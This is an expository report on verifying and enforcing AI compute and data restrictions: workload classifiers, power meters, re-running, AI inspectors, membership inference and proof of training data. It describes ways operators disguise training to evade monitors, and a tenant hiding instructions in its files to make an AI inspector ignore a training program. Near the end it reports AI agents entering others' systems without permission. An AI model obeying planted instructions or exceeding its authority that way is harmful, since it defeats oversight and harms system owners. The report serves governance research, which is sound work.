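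Rahman and Tajdari then disguised training in 20 ways, for example by mixing it with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on all the others. It caught 92.2 per cent on average, but only 43 per cent of the hardest cases. Another weakness is that the operator's software reads the counters and could report false values. This matters little when a cloud firm monitors a tenant, because the tenant does not control the host machine, but it is a problem when a government monitors the cloud firm, which does control it.

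An external sensor does not rely on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a meter on a whole facility's power supply. Their program tracks changes in the once-a-second rhythm of training. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, but they tested the method only on simulated power data.

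| Source of the readings | Evidence | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters in the chip | 1,404 runs, nine chip types | 98.2% accuracy | 43% caught |
| Probe on one chip's power cables | 930 recordings, one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Meter on the facility's supply | Simulation | At least 96% caught, with 1% false alarms | As little as 27% of five-minute periods caught, but at least 87% of runs over a day |

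Hiding a training run also slows it down or requires more compute. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. To defeat the facility meter, an operator has to vary the amount of work in each training step drastically. In small experiments, Kimpson and colleagues found that this required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train an equally good model. An operator might accept that for a small project, but for a large one it would mean renting or smuggling about two to nearly four times as many chips, or training for that much longer.

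A classifier can only learn the disguises its developer thought of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore tests for departures from the declared work instead. An inspector records the chip's supply current while it does that work, and a program later raises an alarm when the current looks like anything else. On one H200 running a small model, the program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

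This chip produced only one false alarm, but if every chip behaved the same way, a cluster of 1,000 would produce about 2,700 a day. An inspector would have to combine alarms from many chips before sending anyone to investigate. The method also depends on an honest first recording. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level, the program completely missed one kind of hidden training. Extra alarms on declared work might have warned the inspector, but the program raised none.

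Network traffic can also help show whether chips are being used for training, because chips that train together must keep exchanging corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the corrections come to 200 gigabytes a step. Text for users requires far less data, with 100,000 words a second coming to under one megabyte. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest preventing training by letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but limiting each group's outside connection to what text requires. At one gigabit a second, the corrections for each step would take about 27 minutes to send. Training methods that exchange data less often would weaken the limit, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in such methods among the main difficulties of verification.

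Workload classification may also become less useful as AI changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart, and that models increasingly gain ability from extra computing while they answer. The distinction already matters little for the American rental limit, which covers both. A classifier that recognises inference also cannot establish what the inference is for, so it could not confirm that the Singaporean tenant is recommending shoes.

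### What a power meter cannot rule out

Even if a meter shows what kind of work is running, an inspector also wants to know how much. Every operation uses energy, so the electricity bill should limit the total. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, and the operator controls all three. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work this uncertainty could conceal. Leaving aside fans and other overheads, their energy limit is:

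Largest hidden work = declared operations × (highest − lowest energy per declared operation) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose a cluster can do 100 units of work a day and its operator declares 50. Each declared unit could plausibly use between 0.8 and 1.2 kilowatt-hours, so the inspector has to accept a total of up to 60 kilowatt-hours. If the operator does the declared work as efficiently as possible, it uses 40 and leaves 20 to spare. Hidden work in a number format that needs only 0.4 kilowatt-hours a unit could then add another 50 units without exceeding 60 kilowatt-hours. The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free, which it does here.

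Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that an operator using Nvidia's A100 chips could hide work equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's capacity. The worst-case figure was 116 per cent, which can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The worst case assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheat at once, which real hardware may not allow. When the inspector could re-run the declared work and impose the strictest conditions, the operator could hide at most 5.9 per cent. If the Malaysian operator's 4,000 H100s behaved similarly, the hidden work would fall from the equivalent of 1,640 chips to 236. Power meters are therefore much more useful when combined with re-running.

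### Re-running a sample of declared work

An inspector can check work by re-running it. The operator logs each job's inputs, model, software and output. The inspector later picks jobs at random, re-runs them on a machine that the operator does not control, and compares the results. If 1 per cent of the log entries are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false entry (1 − 0.99^300). If only 0.1 per cent are false, the sample has to be about ten times as large for the same chance.

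Honest work may fail this check because of rounding. Chips add thousands of numbers in parallel and round as they go, so a different order of addition can change the last digits. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that an honest re-run on other hardware may therefore not match the original exactly. If inspectors accept near matches, a dishonest operator could, for instance, alter the software to free up time for undeclared work and blame the differences on rounding.

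Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that most of these differences are predictable. When the re-run used the same type of chip, software and number format, and processed the same number of requests together, the results matched to the last bit, except with a few routines for compressed models. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips, including the A100 and H100, on ordinary processors, and ran a complete four-billion-parameter model through it. An inspector could therefore check a small sample without a copy of the operator's cluster. The operator would have to record one extra number for each pass through the model. An earlier method, which made results independent of the number of requests processed together, had slowed the system by about 20 per cent.

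Cankaya tested inference only. For training, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) refers to a proposal for "training transcripts", in which the developer saves snapshots of the model during training. An inspector could then re-run the steps between two snapshots, if the developer also supplied the training data it actually used. Re-running either inference or training exposes secret models and data to the machine that does the checking. Scher and Thiergart call a computing centre that rival states would both trust with such secrets "a tall order". An inspector also cannot detect unlogged jobs by re-running logged ones, and so still needs chip-hours or power readings to estimate how much work is missing.

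### Hardware that reports its own use

A hardware-enabled mechanism could make the operator's reports harder to falsify. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes mechanisms with three levels of detail. The simplest is a meter on the chip that counts clock cycles or other signs of activity. A more detailed mechanism has the chip classify its workload and sign the result. The most detailed confirms a particular property of a job without revealing the customer's code or data.

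A design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) would put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips it may connect to. A sealed case would destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* placed the wider FlexHEG project at an early design stage in April 2026. Scher and Thiergart had assumed that someone would do the work, so the delay does not show that the design is impossible.

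Tamper-resistant reporting would make readings like those from Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence reliable, but it did not exist when Kimpson and colleagues surveyed the field in November 2026.

### The AI inspector

None of these measurements would show whether the Singaporean tenant only recommends products, as it claims. Its code might, but the code is a trade secret. A regulator could send a human expert to read it, but the expert would still know the secret afterwards. An AI model can read the code, report whether it supports the claim, and then be erased.

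*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, proposed using capable models as go-betweens for parties that do not trust each other. The model would work under strict limits on its inputs and outputs and retain nothing afterwards. It would run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor can prove to outsiders which program it has loaded there, a process called attestation.

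Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, turned a similar idea into a detailed procedure for inspecting secret code. Applied to the Singaporean tenant, it would run roughly like this:

1. The regulator and the tenant examine the inspector, meaning the model, its instructions and the program around it. Each calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part changes. They also agree on limits, such as 40 questions and 50 requests for files per question.
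2. The tenant calculates a hash for every file of its code and job logs, then signs the list. It can no longer swap a file without detection.
3. The inspector starts up in the sealed environment. The processor signs a statement of what it has loaded, which both sides compare with the agreed hash.
4. The regulator asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether any program in the files trains a language model. The inspector searches and reads the files, and checks each one against the signed list. Both the inspector and the tenant's computer keep a running record of the exchange.
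5. A filter releases only one of four words: true, false, unsure or error. The inspector's reasoning goes into an encrypted report that only the tenant can open, for use in a later dispute.
6. The tenant signs to confirm which evidence it supplied, and the regulator receives the signed answer. A rule agreed in advance turns the set of answers into "compliant" or "not compliant".

The filter limits how much the regulator can learn. Each answer is one of four words and conveys at most two bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. That is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key, but four sessions could in theory reveal 320 bits, so the limit has to cover all inspections together. A single "true" can also be valuable to a competitor if the question is whether the tenant uses a particular technique.

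Both sides have to trust the processor's manufacturer, because its key signs the proof of what is running. A Chinese company in a dispute with the American government might not want to rely on Intel or Nvidia. Both sides must also trust the model. They can confirm that the agreed model is running, but examining its parameters won't reliably show how it will behave on unfamiliar code. The tenant has to accept the risk that the model will mistake lawful code for a breach and report it.

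The tenant could also show the inspector one set of files and run another on the chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how AI and cryptography can support each other, outlines a remedy in which the inspector ties its finding to the hash of the code it read, and the chips prove through attestation that they are running code with the same hash. The chips would have to do this continually, because the tenant could change programs after the inspection.

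The tenant could also hide instructions in its files that tell the inspector, for example, to ignore a training program. Rowstron concedes that the procedure cannot prevent this. The procedure does leave a signed record of the file that contained the instructions, which should deter a tenant that fears a later investigation. But the tenant keeps that record, so the regulator would need a legal power to demand it.

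Rowstron tested the procedure on the public code of 21 computer science papers, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Answering five questions about one set of code took between 20 and 85 minutes. Two of the questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. Five of the answers to these two questions were unexpectedly negative or partial, and they appeared correct when a person checked them. When Rowstron paired each set of code with the wrong paper, the model correctly answered "no" to both questions every time.

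The answers were less stable for the other three questions, which covered whether the code seemed complete and tested, how good it was and whether its cryptography was correct. None of these depends on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 answers changed when the paper did. That is 29 per cent, although Rowstron puts it at under 20 per cent. A regulator could therefore rely more on an AI inspector for a specific question, such as whether a training program is present, than for a judgement, such as whether safeguards are adequate.

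Rowstron only imitated the sealed environment and sent the code to Google's model outside it. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, used a real one, with an Intel processor and an H100. The H100 produced signed proof of its state through Nvidia's attestation service, although Fleet Intelligence does not offer this for H100s. Duddu and He had models with seven to nine billion parameters answer questions about confidential documents while a second model checked the answers for leaks. They report that leakage was negligible, even when the questions were designed to extract secrets, and that scores on general tests fell by less than six percentage points. They also cite earlier measurements in which running a model in a sealed environment slowed it by less than 7 per cent.

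Duddu and He did not test physical attacks on the sealed hardware, which matter if a hostile operator owns the building. Their models were also much smaller than the one Rowstron used to read code. An inspection of a chip operator would need to run the stronger model in the real sealed environment and cover job logs as well as code, which neither experiment tried.

### What the verification frameworks consider ready

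Researchers who study verification of AI agreements mostly favour methods that rely on people over technical ones in the short term. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that inspectors with access could count chips and install cameras immediately, but that most technical methods needed years of research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. These need little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The other three use security features in chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get round all three of these until research advances considerably.

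The 2026 experiments advance the work on sensors. Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to classify a well-resourced state's computing work by its power draw, but that it might be feasible if inspectors could first record the permitted work. Kimpson's study of the H200 tested this approach and supports their view, but it covered only one chip and an operator who did not adapt to the detector. Baker and colleagues also want designs for tamper-proof sensors and server cases, which the 2026 experiments did not attempt.

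AI has a small part in these frameworks. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a mutually trusted AI system could test a rival's models, if the technology develops favourably. They also imagine AI systems that refuse to help their owners break an agreement. They think a few years of research could achieve this for the systems of 2024, but that it might be extremely difficult for more capable ones. AI inspectors are not among the six layers of Baker and colleagues' scheme, or among the 15 categories of control that Koopmanschap and Barten drew in 2026 from eight proposals for keeping monitored facilities within the rules. Seven of those proposals include on-site inspectors, three include re-running, and two include customer checks by compute providers.

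### Stopping prohibited use

Once someone has decided that a use is unlawful, the quickest remedy is to refuse service. A cloud firm can suspend an account in minutes, and an AI agent with the right permissions could do it without human help. Suppliers can also refuse further chips, spare parts or software updates. But a cloud firm that is complicit will not suspend the account, and a smuggler with enough chips may not need more from the supplier. Measures built into the chip are meant for these cases.

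| Measure | Could it stop a chip that is offline? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending a cloud account | No | In use |
| Limiting speed or connections at the factory | Yes, from the start | In use for some export models |
| Slowing particular kinds of work | Yes | Tried on graphics cards; a proposal for controlling AI chips |
| Licence that expires | Yes, when it runs out | Proposal |
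| Command that disables the chip | No | Proposal |
| Cutting the power to a site | Yes | Possible with control of the site |

A chip with an expiring licence works normally only while the licence is valid. The authority signs a file that allows, for example, 90 days of use. The chip checks the signature, counts down and stops or slows when the time runs out. A thief who takes the chip on day 10 can use it for another 80 days at most. A shorter licence would stop the thief sooner, but lawful users would depend more heavily on the authority to renew on time. The chip also has to protect its counter and its signature-checking key, or the thief can extend the licence. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include such licences.

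A chip with a disabling command, or kill switch, runs until it receives a signed order to stop. Lawful users need no renewals, but a smuggler can block the order by disconnecting the chip from the internet. Four of the eight proposals include kill switches. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips did not have kill switches and should not have them.

Slowing a chip does less damage if the decision is wrong. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that roughly halved their own speed when they detected a common kind of cryptocurrency mining. It then mistakenly released a test driver that removed the limit on one model. An AI chip that slowed itself when it detected unlicensed training would need a classifier that works even when users disguise the training, and the experiments on power and chip counters have not yet produced a dependable one.

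As a last resort, someone can cut the power to the whole site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable enough to prevent violations at any facility under an inspector's control. But it also stops the work of every lawful customer in the building, and it requires authority over the site, which an American agency does not have in Malaysia.

Remote measures can be used without anyone on site, whatever their legality abroad, but they give great power to whoever holds the signing key. A thief with the key, or an AI system that has access to it and makes a mistake, could stop thousands of chips that hospitals or banks rely on. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action through the chips. A chip could require two signatures, for instance one from the manufacturer and one from a court, before carrying out an order. Waiting for signatures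 would slow down an AI system that acts within seconds, so an enforcer might let the system suspend a cloud account, which a person can quickly restore, but require human signatures to disable hardware.

These measures would not affect most of the chips already smuggled into China. A manufacturer can add licences or disabling commands to future chips, and perhaps to existing ones through a firmware update, but a smuggler has no reason to install the update.

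## Enforcing restrictions on data

Inspectors can count chips but not copies of a dataset, which can cross borders without going through customs. A language model can paraphrase a restricted text, so a copy may not resemble the original. A developer can also train one model on restricted data, have it generate synthetic examples, and train a second model on those. The second model may learn much of what the restricted data contained without being trained on any restricted records.

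### What the rules restrict

Transfer rules limit who may receive data, regardless of how the recipient uses them. The leading American example is the Data Security Program, in effect since 8 April 2025. The Department of Justice's *Data Security* page calls the program's provisions "effectively export controls" on government-related data and on bulk genomic, location, biometric, health and financial data about Americans. They prohibit or restrict transactions that would give "countries of concern", or people and firms those countries control, access to the data. The countries are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, according to McDermott's *Navigating The DOJ's Final Rule* (2025), which traces the rule partly to a fear that AI could draw intelligence from bulk data. The law firm White & Case (2026) confirmed in August that every part of the rule now applies.

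The threshold for "bulk" depends on the type of data. It is more than 100 people for genomes and more than 10,000 for financial data, and the rule adds up transfers over twelve months. National Law Review's *Looming Class Action Litigation Risk and DOJ's Bulk Sensitive Data Transfer Rule* gives the maximum civil penalty as $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful offenders face up to 20 years in prison.

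The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, generally allows personal data to leave the European Economic Area only if the destination's law or a contract protects them adequately. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not ensured such protection when staff in China accessed European users' data remotely. TikTok appealed. China relaxed its own rules on data exports in March 2024, but still requires a government security assessment before a company exports data that the state classes as important, or sensitive personal data on 10,000 or more people in a year.

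Rules on training can apply even to data that a developer obtained lawfully. Under the GDPR, a developer needs a legal basis to train on personal data. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets developers mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. In the United States, training on copyrighted works without permission is lawful if it is "fair use", and trial courts disagreed in 2025 about whether it is. Two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them, though one held that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. A court in Delaware ruled against a company that had used a competitor's legal summaries to build its own search tool.

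Restrictions on hazardous data are mostly proposals, and they concern biological data that could help a model predict or design dangerous properties of viruses. In 2026, researchers proposed "Biosecurity Data Levels" in *Science*, which would leave most biological data open and put access controls on the riskiest. The proposal is not law. Some developers voluntarily leave such data out of training. The Arc Institute, for example, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms when it trained Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025.

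### Inspecting outgoing transfers

A company subject to a transfer rule can install a classifier where its network meets the internet. The software compares each outgoing file with fingerprints of known sensitive records and looks for patterns such as names beside diagnoses or long strings of the four letters that represent DNA bases. A language model can then assess files that match no fixed pattern, and the system blocks a suspicious transfer or refers it to a person. To apply the American rule, the system must also identify who owns the recipient by tracing company records, which is as uncertain here as in a search for chip smugglers.

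The classifier has to be able to read the file. If an employee encrypts it first, the software can detect only its size and destination. The classifier also can't enforce the rule's 100-person threshold by checking each transfer separately. A laboratory that sends 60 genomes to a Chinese partner in March and 60 more in September exceeds the threshold, although neither transfer does so alone. The classifier therefore needs to keep a running total for each recipient and recognise when both files describe the same people.

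Mondaq's *The DOJ Bulk Data Security Program*, a commentary rather than official guidance, lists control of outgoing traffic among six measures that advisers usually recommend. It argues that blocking transfers is not enough, because investigators may ask 18 months later whether a barred person could have accessed a dataset on a given day, and a company that kept no record of its past permissions cannot answer. If that is right, an AI system's logs may be as important as its ability to block transfers.

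Regulators also depend on those records. During the Irish inquiry, TikTok maintained that it did not store European users' data in China, but in April 2025 it told the regulator it had found some on servers there.

### Reviewing declared datasets

If a developer declares its training data, software can search it for restricted material. Exact copies are easy to find by calculating a hash for each restricted passage and looking for the same hash in the dataset. To find altered copies, the software can divide documents into short overlapping fragments and count how many match, or use a language model to compare the documents' meaning. Using a language model takes far more computation because the model has to process the text.

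*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with OLMo 2, an open language model whose developer publishes its training data. The researchers searched 8.3 tebibytes of text for passages of at least 40 words that also appeared in their own test documents. They found and removed 156 overlapping documents, but acknowledge that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. Searching a whole training set is therefore practical, but a clean result rules out only the kinds of copy that the program can recognise.

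The search is also useless if the developer declares the wrong dataset. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary is too coarse to show whether a particular document was included. A regulator could have an AI inspector read the full dataset without disclosing its contents, but the regulator would still need evidence that the developer had trained the model on that data and no other.

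### Membership inference

Membership inference examines a model for evidence that a particular record was in its training data. A model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text it was not trained on. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to recognise this difference and showed that commercial classification models could reveal whether a record was in their training data. With language models, testers usually examine the probability the model gives to each successive word of a document.

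A document can also be easy to predict because it resembles something in the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that tests often wrongly flag such documents as training data. They describe a scenario in which an investigator accuses a company in court and the company discredits the test by showing how often it makes this mistake.

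Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more general objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. A court would want to know how often the test gives a positive result for a developer who did not use the disputed text. To measure that, the tester would have to train the same model many times without the text and count the positive results. For a commercial model, this would require access to a secret training set and an enormous amount of computing. Testing the model on newer documents, which it cannot have been trained on, doesn't solve the problem, because they also differ from older ones in subject and vocabulary.

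Experiments on open models show that tests for whether a document was used in training give only a weak signal. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models for comparison. They scored the test by the probability that it ranks a random training document above a random unused one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Under typical training conditions, the score never reached 0.7. When a small model went through half as much data twice, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.744, which suggests that repetition makes data easier to detect. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports limited success in detecting data from a model's main training, and more success with fine-tuned models, which developers adapt with a smaller dataset after the main training.

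The experiment by Banaei and colleagues comes closer to the ideal that Zhang and colleagues thought out of reach. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated OLMo 2's last main training stage with the chosen documents inserted, and compared the result with the official model, which was trained on the same data without them. Even with this near-perfect comparison, the test identified only 3.8 per cent of the inserted documents when limited to wrongly flagging at most 1 per cent of unused ones. At those rates, a regulator testing 1,000 documents, of which the developer had used 100, would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag nine. A refined score with separate thresholds for each kind of document raised the detection rate to 31.4 per cent, though the researchers added that analysis after fixing their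 plan.

The test works much better on a collection. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the developer had used the collection, at a 5 per cent risk of a false accusation, which is high for a legal sanction. By the usual statistical approximation, about 30 pairs would reduce that risk to one in 1,000. But a regulator would rarely have such a good comparison model. With an earlier published version of OLMo 2 as the comparison, it would need 87 pairs instead of 13. Without any comparison model, the test did little better than chance on individual documents.

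*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) covers the case where a regulator needs a list of specific documents that a model was trained on. It sets a limit on the expected share of false entries. With a limit of 5 per cent, a list of 200 documents should contain, on average, at most about ten false entries. This is more useful than a general accuracy figure, but it depends on knowing how the model scores documents it never processed, and Zhang and colleagues dispute that this can be known for commercial models.

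They recommend preparing the evidence before releasing the data. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article. If it later suspects a developer, it asks how probable the model finds that number compared with the other possible ones. When the developer has not used the article, the true number should rank no higher than any other, so:

Chance of a false accusation ≤ accepted ranks ÷ possible numbers = 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = one in a million

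Here the publisher accuses the developer only if the true number ranks in the top 1,000. The calculation doesn't require knowing what is in the training set, but the publisher must have chosen the number at random and the developer must not have removed it.

Planted phrases may be harder to remove. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that they remained detectable after complete paraphrasing, scoring above 0.86 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. That result comes from simulations, and the method has not yet passed a test on real language models.

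Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction as proof that a model was trained on a text, because coincidence is not a plausible explanation when a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word. The New York Times relied on such passages when it sued OpenAI in 2023. A failure to extract a text does not clear the developer, however, because a model may have learned from the text without being able to reproduce it.

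### Proof of training data

A developer can also prove its case by keeping records. In a proof-of-training-data protocol, it shows that a declared dataset and a record of the training produce the final model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed checking such records on a closed computing cluster that both sides trust, so that the verifier never takes the data away. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how a verifier could avoid re-running all the training between saved snapshots:

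1. Before training, the developer calculates a hash of the whole dataset. The hash determines the model's random starting values and the order of the data, so changing one record afterwards would reshuffle everything.
2. The verifier tests each snapshot on a sample of the data. A model briefly predicts data especially well just after training on them, so each snapshot should do best on the stretch immediately before it.
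3. The verifier re-runs any stretch that looks suspicious.

Excluding the re-runs, checking 1 per cent of the data takes about 1.3 per cent of the compute used for the original training. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the checks exposed spliced training runs, invented snapshots and developers that had used less data than they claimed. They were worse at detecting undeclared data, because a verifier cannot test the model on data it does not have. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition within a few stretches of training would escape detection. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the data are unknown in advance. It also requires the verifier to see the developer's data, code and model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed how to prove that a developer had *not* used a dataset as a question for future research.

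*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a partial solution, a program that makes a signed fingerprint of the model and the data at every update and re-runs a random 1 per cent of updates during training. If a developer adds undeclared data to 100 updates, the program has about a 63 per cent chance of re-running at least one of them. The chance is over 99 per cent for 500 updates, but only 1 per cent for a single update. In tests on models with up to two billion parameters, the program lengthened training by at most 19 per cent. It detected additions that the 2023 statistical check could not reliably find, and a verifier can search its record to confirm that a given passage is absent.

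All of this assumes that the developer cannot forge the program's output. Liu and Sharma protect the program by making its code hard to decipher, but it runs on the developer's own machine, and a well-funded developer could spend months reverse-engineering it.

A zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement without revealing the information behind it, would remove the need for that trust. The obstacle is the time needed to compute the proof. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image model. At that rate, the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take about six months. The paper's own method proves how well a finished model predicts texts that an auditor chooses. It takes 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model, but it does not prove what data the developer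 used.

Proving how a model was fine-tuned takes less computation than proving how it was originally trained. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls fine-tuning the natural starting point, because the developer can leave the large model unchanged and train only a small added part. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that every training batch came from a list of permitted data that the developer fixed in advance. The proof does not cover the data used to train the original model.

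### A suspected biological dataset

Suppose an archive holds laboratory measurements of 5,000 altered virus proteins, and a future law restricts this data to approved users. A company without approval publishes a model that predicts such measurements unusually well, and a regulator suspects the company trained it on the archive.

| Method | What it could prove | What would remain doubtful |
|---|---|---|
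| Classifier on approved users' outgoing transfers | That a laboratory sent out records matching the archive | What an encrypted file contained, and whether it reached the company |
| AI review of the declared dataset | That it contains the proteins or close variants | If it doesn't, whether the company declared everything |
| Membership inference | That the model predicts the archive's records better than comparable unused ones | Which records the company used, and whether the comparison was fair |
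| Planted records | That the model learned from the archive, with a known risk of error | How the company got the records; no help if the archive planted none |
| Proof of training data | That the declared data and recorded training produced the model | Whether the declared data include synthetic records derived from the archive; no help if the company kept no proof |

The developer's obvious defence is that the model learned from related viruses in public databases. A regulator must take this defence seriously because, in the experiment with OLMo 2, training on the inserted scientific papers also improved the model's predictions of other papers from the same source, which it had never processed. That general improvement was larger than the additional gain from processing a particular paper. A test showing only that a model performed unusually well on the archive's proteins would therefore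 be very weak evidence that it had been trained on them.

The archive could prepare for this defence by choosing, say, 50 records at random and withholding them from all users. If the model later predicts the released records better than the withheld ones, resemblance to public data can't easily explain the difference, because the archive chose which records to release by chance. The 13 pairs that were enough for OLMo 2 would probably be too few here, because the inserted documents averaged about 5,400 tokens (words or parts of words), whereas a protein may have only a few hundred letters. However, developers often train on a small, valuable dataset several times, and Banaei and colleagues could identify most individual papers once the model had processed them between four and eight times.

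Planted numbers would also need adapting, because a model trained only on protein sequences never processes the number beside a record. The archive would have to hide the random element in the sequence itself, without misleading scientists who use the data.

Even a strong result would not show that the company knew where the data came from, since it might have bought the data from an intermediary under another name. A negative result would not clear the company either, because it could have trained on synthetic records that another model generated from the archive. Tests on the model would be most useful to the regulator as grounds for demanding the company's training records, emails and invoices. A law could also require developers of biological models to keep a proof of training data from the start, since nobody can reconstruct a reliable one afterwards.

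### Regulators and the deletion of models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looks for data sales that are unlawful under a separate law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024. On 9 February 2026 it sent warning letters to 13 data brokers, according to Mayer Brown's *Cross-Border Transfers Of American Personal Information Carry Heightened Regulatory, Litigation Risks* (2026). The FTC had found that these brokers offered information on whether people served in the armed forces. It wrote that it was "monitoring the marketplace", which could mean that it uses an AI system or just that staff read brokers' websites.

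The FTC has also made companies delete models. Under a 2021 settlement, the photo-storage company Everalbum had to delete face-recognition models developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms derived from data it had unlawfully collected from children. Both cases rested on how the companies had collected and used the data, not on tests of their models. In Europe, the board of national data protection authorities said in December 2024 that its members could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data if milder measures were not enough.

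Deleting a model is a severe remedy when the unlawful data were a small part of the training set, because the developer loses everything else the model learned. In a September 2025 copyright settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion and to destroy its pirated book files, but it did not have to delete its models.

In the biological case, a deletion order would come too late to contain the model. The company has already published it, and the order would bind the company but not anyone who has downloaded a copy. An inspector could recognise an exact copy by its hash, but a little more training would change the hash. Deletion works better against a company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access, because the order shuts down a service that customers and regulators can see.

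## Errors, evasion and AI agents that exceed their authority

An enforcer that checks thousands of sites will make many mistakes, even with a good detector, and the operators it is looking for will change their behaviour to avoid detection. A third problem emerged in 2026, when AI developers and a British government institute reported that AI agents had entered other people's computer systems without permission while working on tasks people had given them.

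### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an AI system monitors 10,000 data centres, of which 1 per cent are in breach of a rule. It catches 95 per cent of the breaches and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the compliant sites. These rates are invented, but the number of sites is realistic: Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 MW, roughly what 100 H100s need. The system would produce:

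True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95

False alarms: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

Share of alarms that are correct: 95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

Five alarms in six are false because there are 99 compliant sites for every one in breach. If only 0.1 per cent of sites were in breach, about 2 per cent of alarms would be correct. If the system scans every site weekly and its errors are independent from one scan to the next, a compliant site has a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

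A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Before any alarm, the odds that a site is in breach are 1 to 99. A site in breach is 19 times as likely as a compliant one to set off the detector (95 per cent against 5), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 19. After one alarm the odds are 19 to 99, and after two they are 361 to 99, a probability of about 78 per cent.

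Independent checks are hard to achieve, however. A cryptocurrency mine that resembles an AI data centre in electricity records may also resemble one in infrared images, because the records and the images both reflect steady power use. If the second check repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 27 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. Ownership records or a tip from an employee would therefore add more information than another sensor that measures much the same thing.

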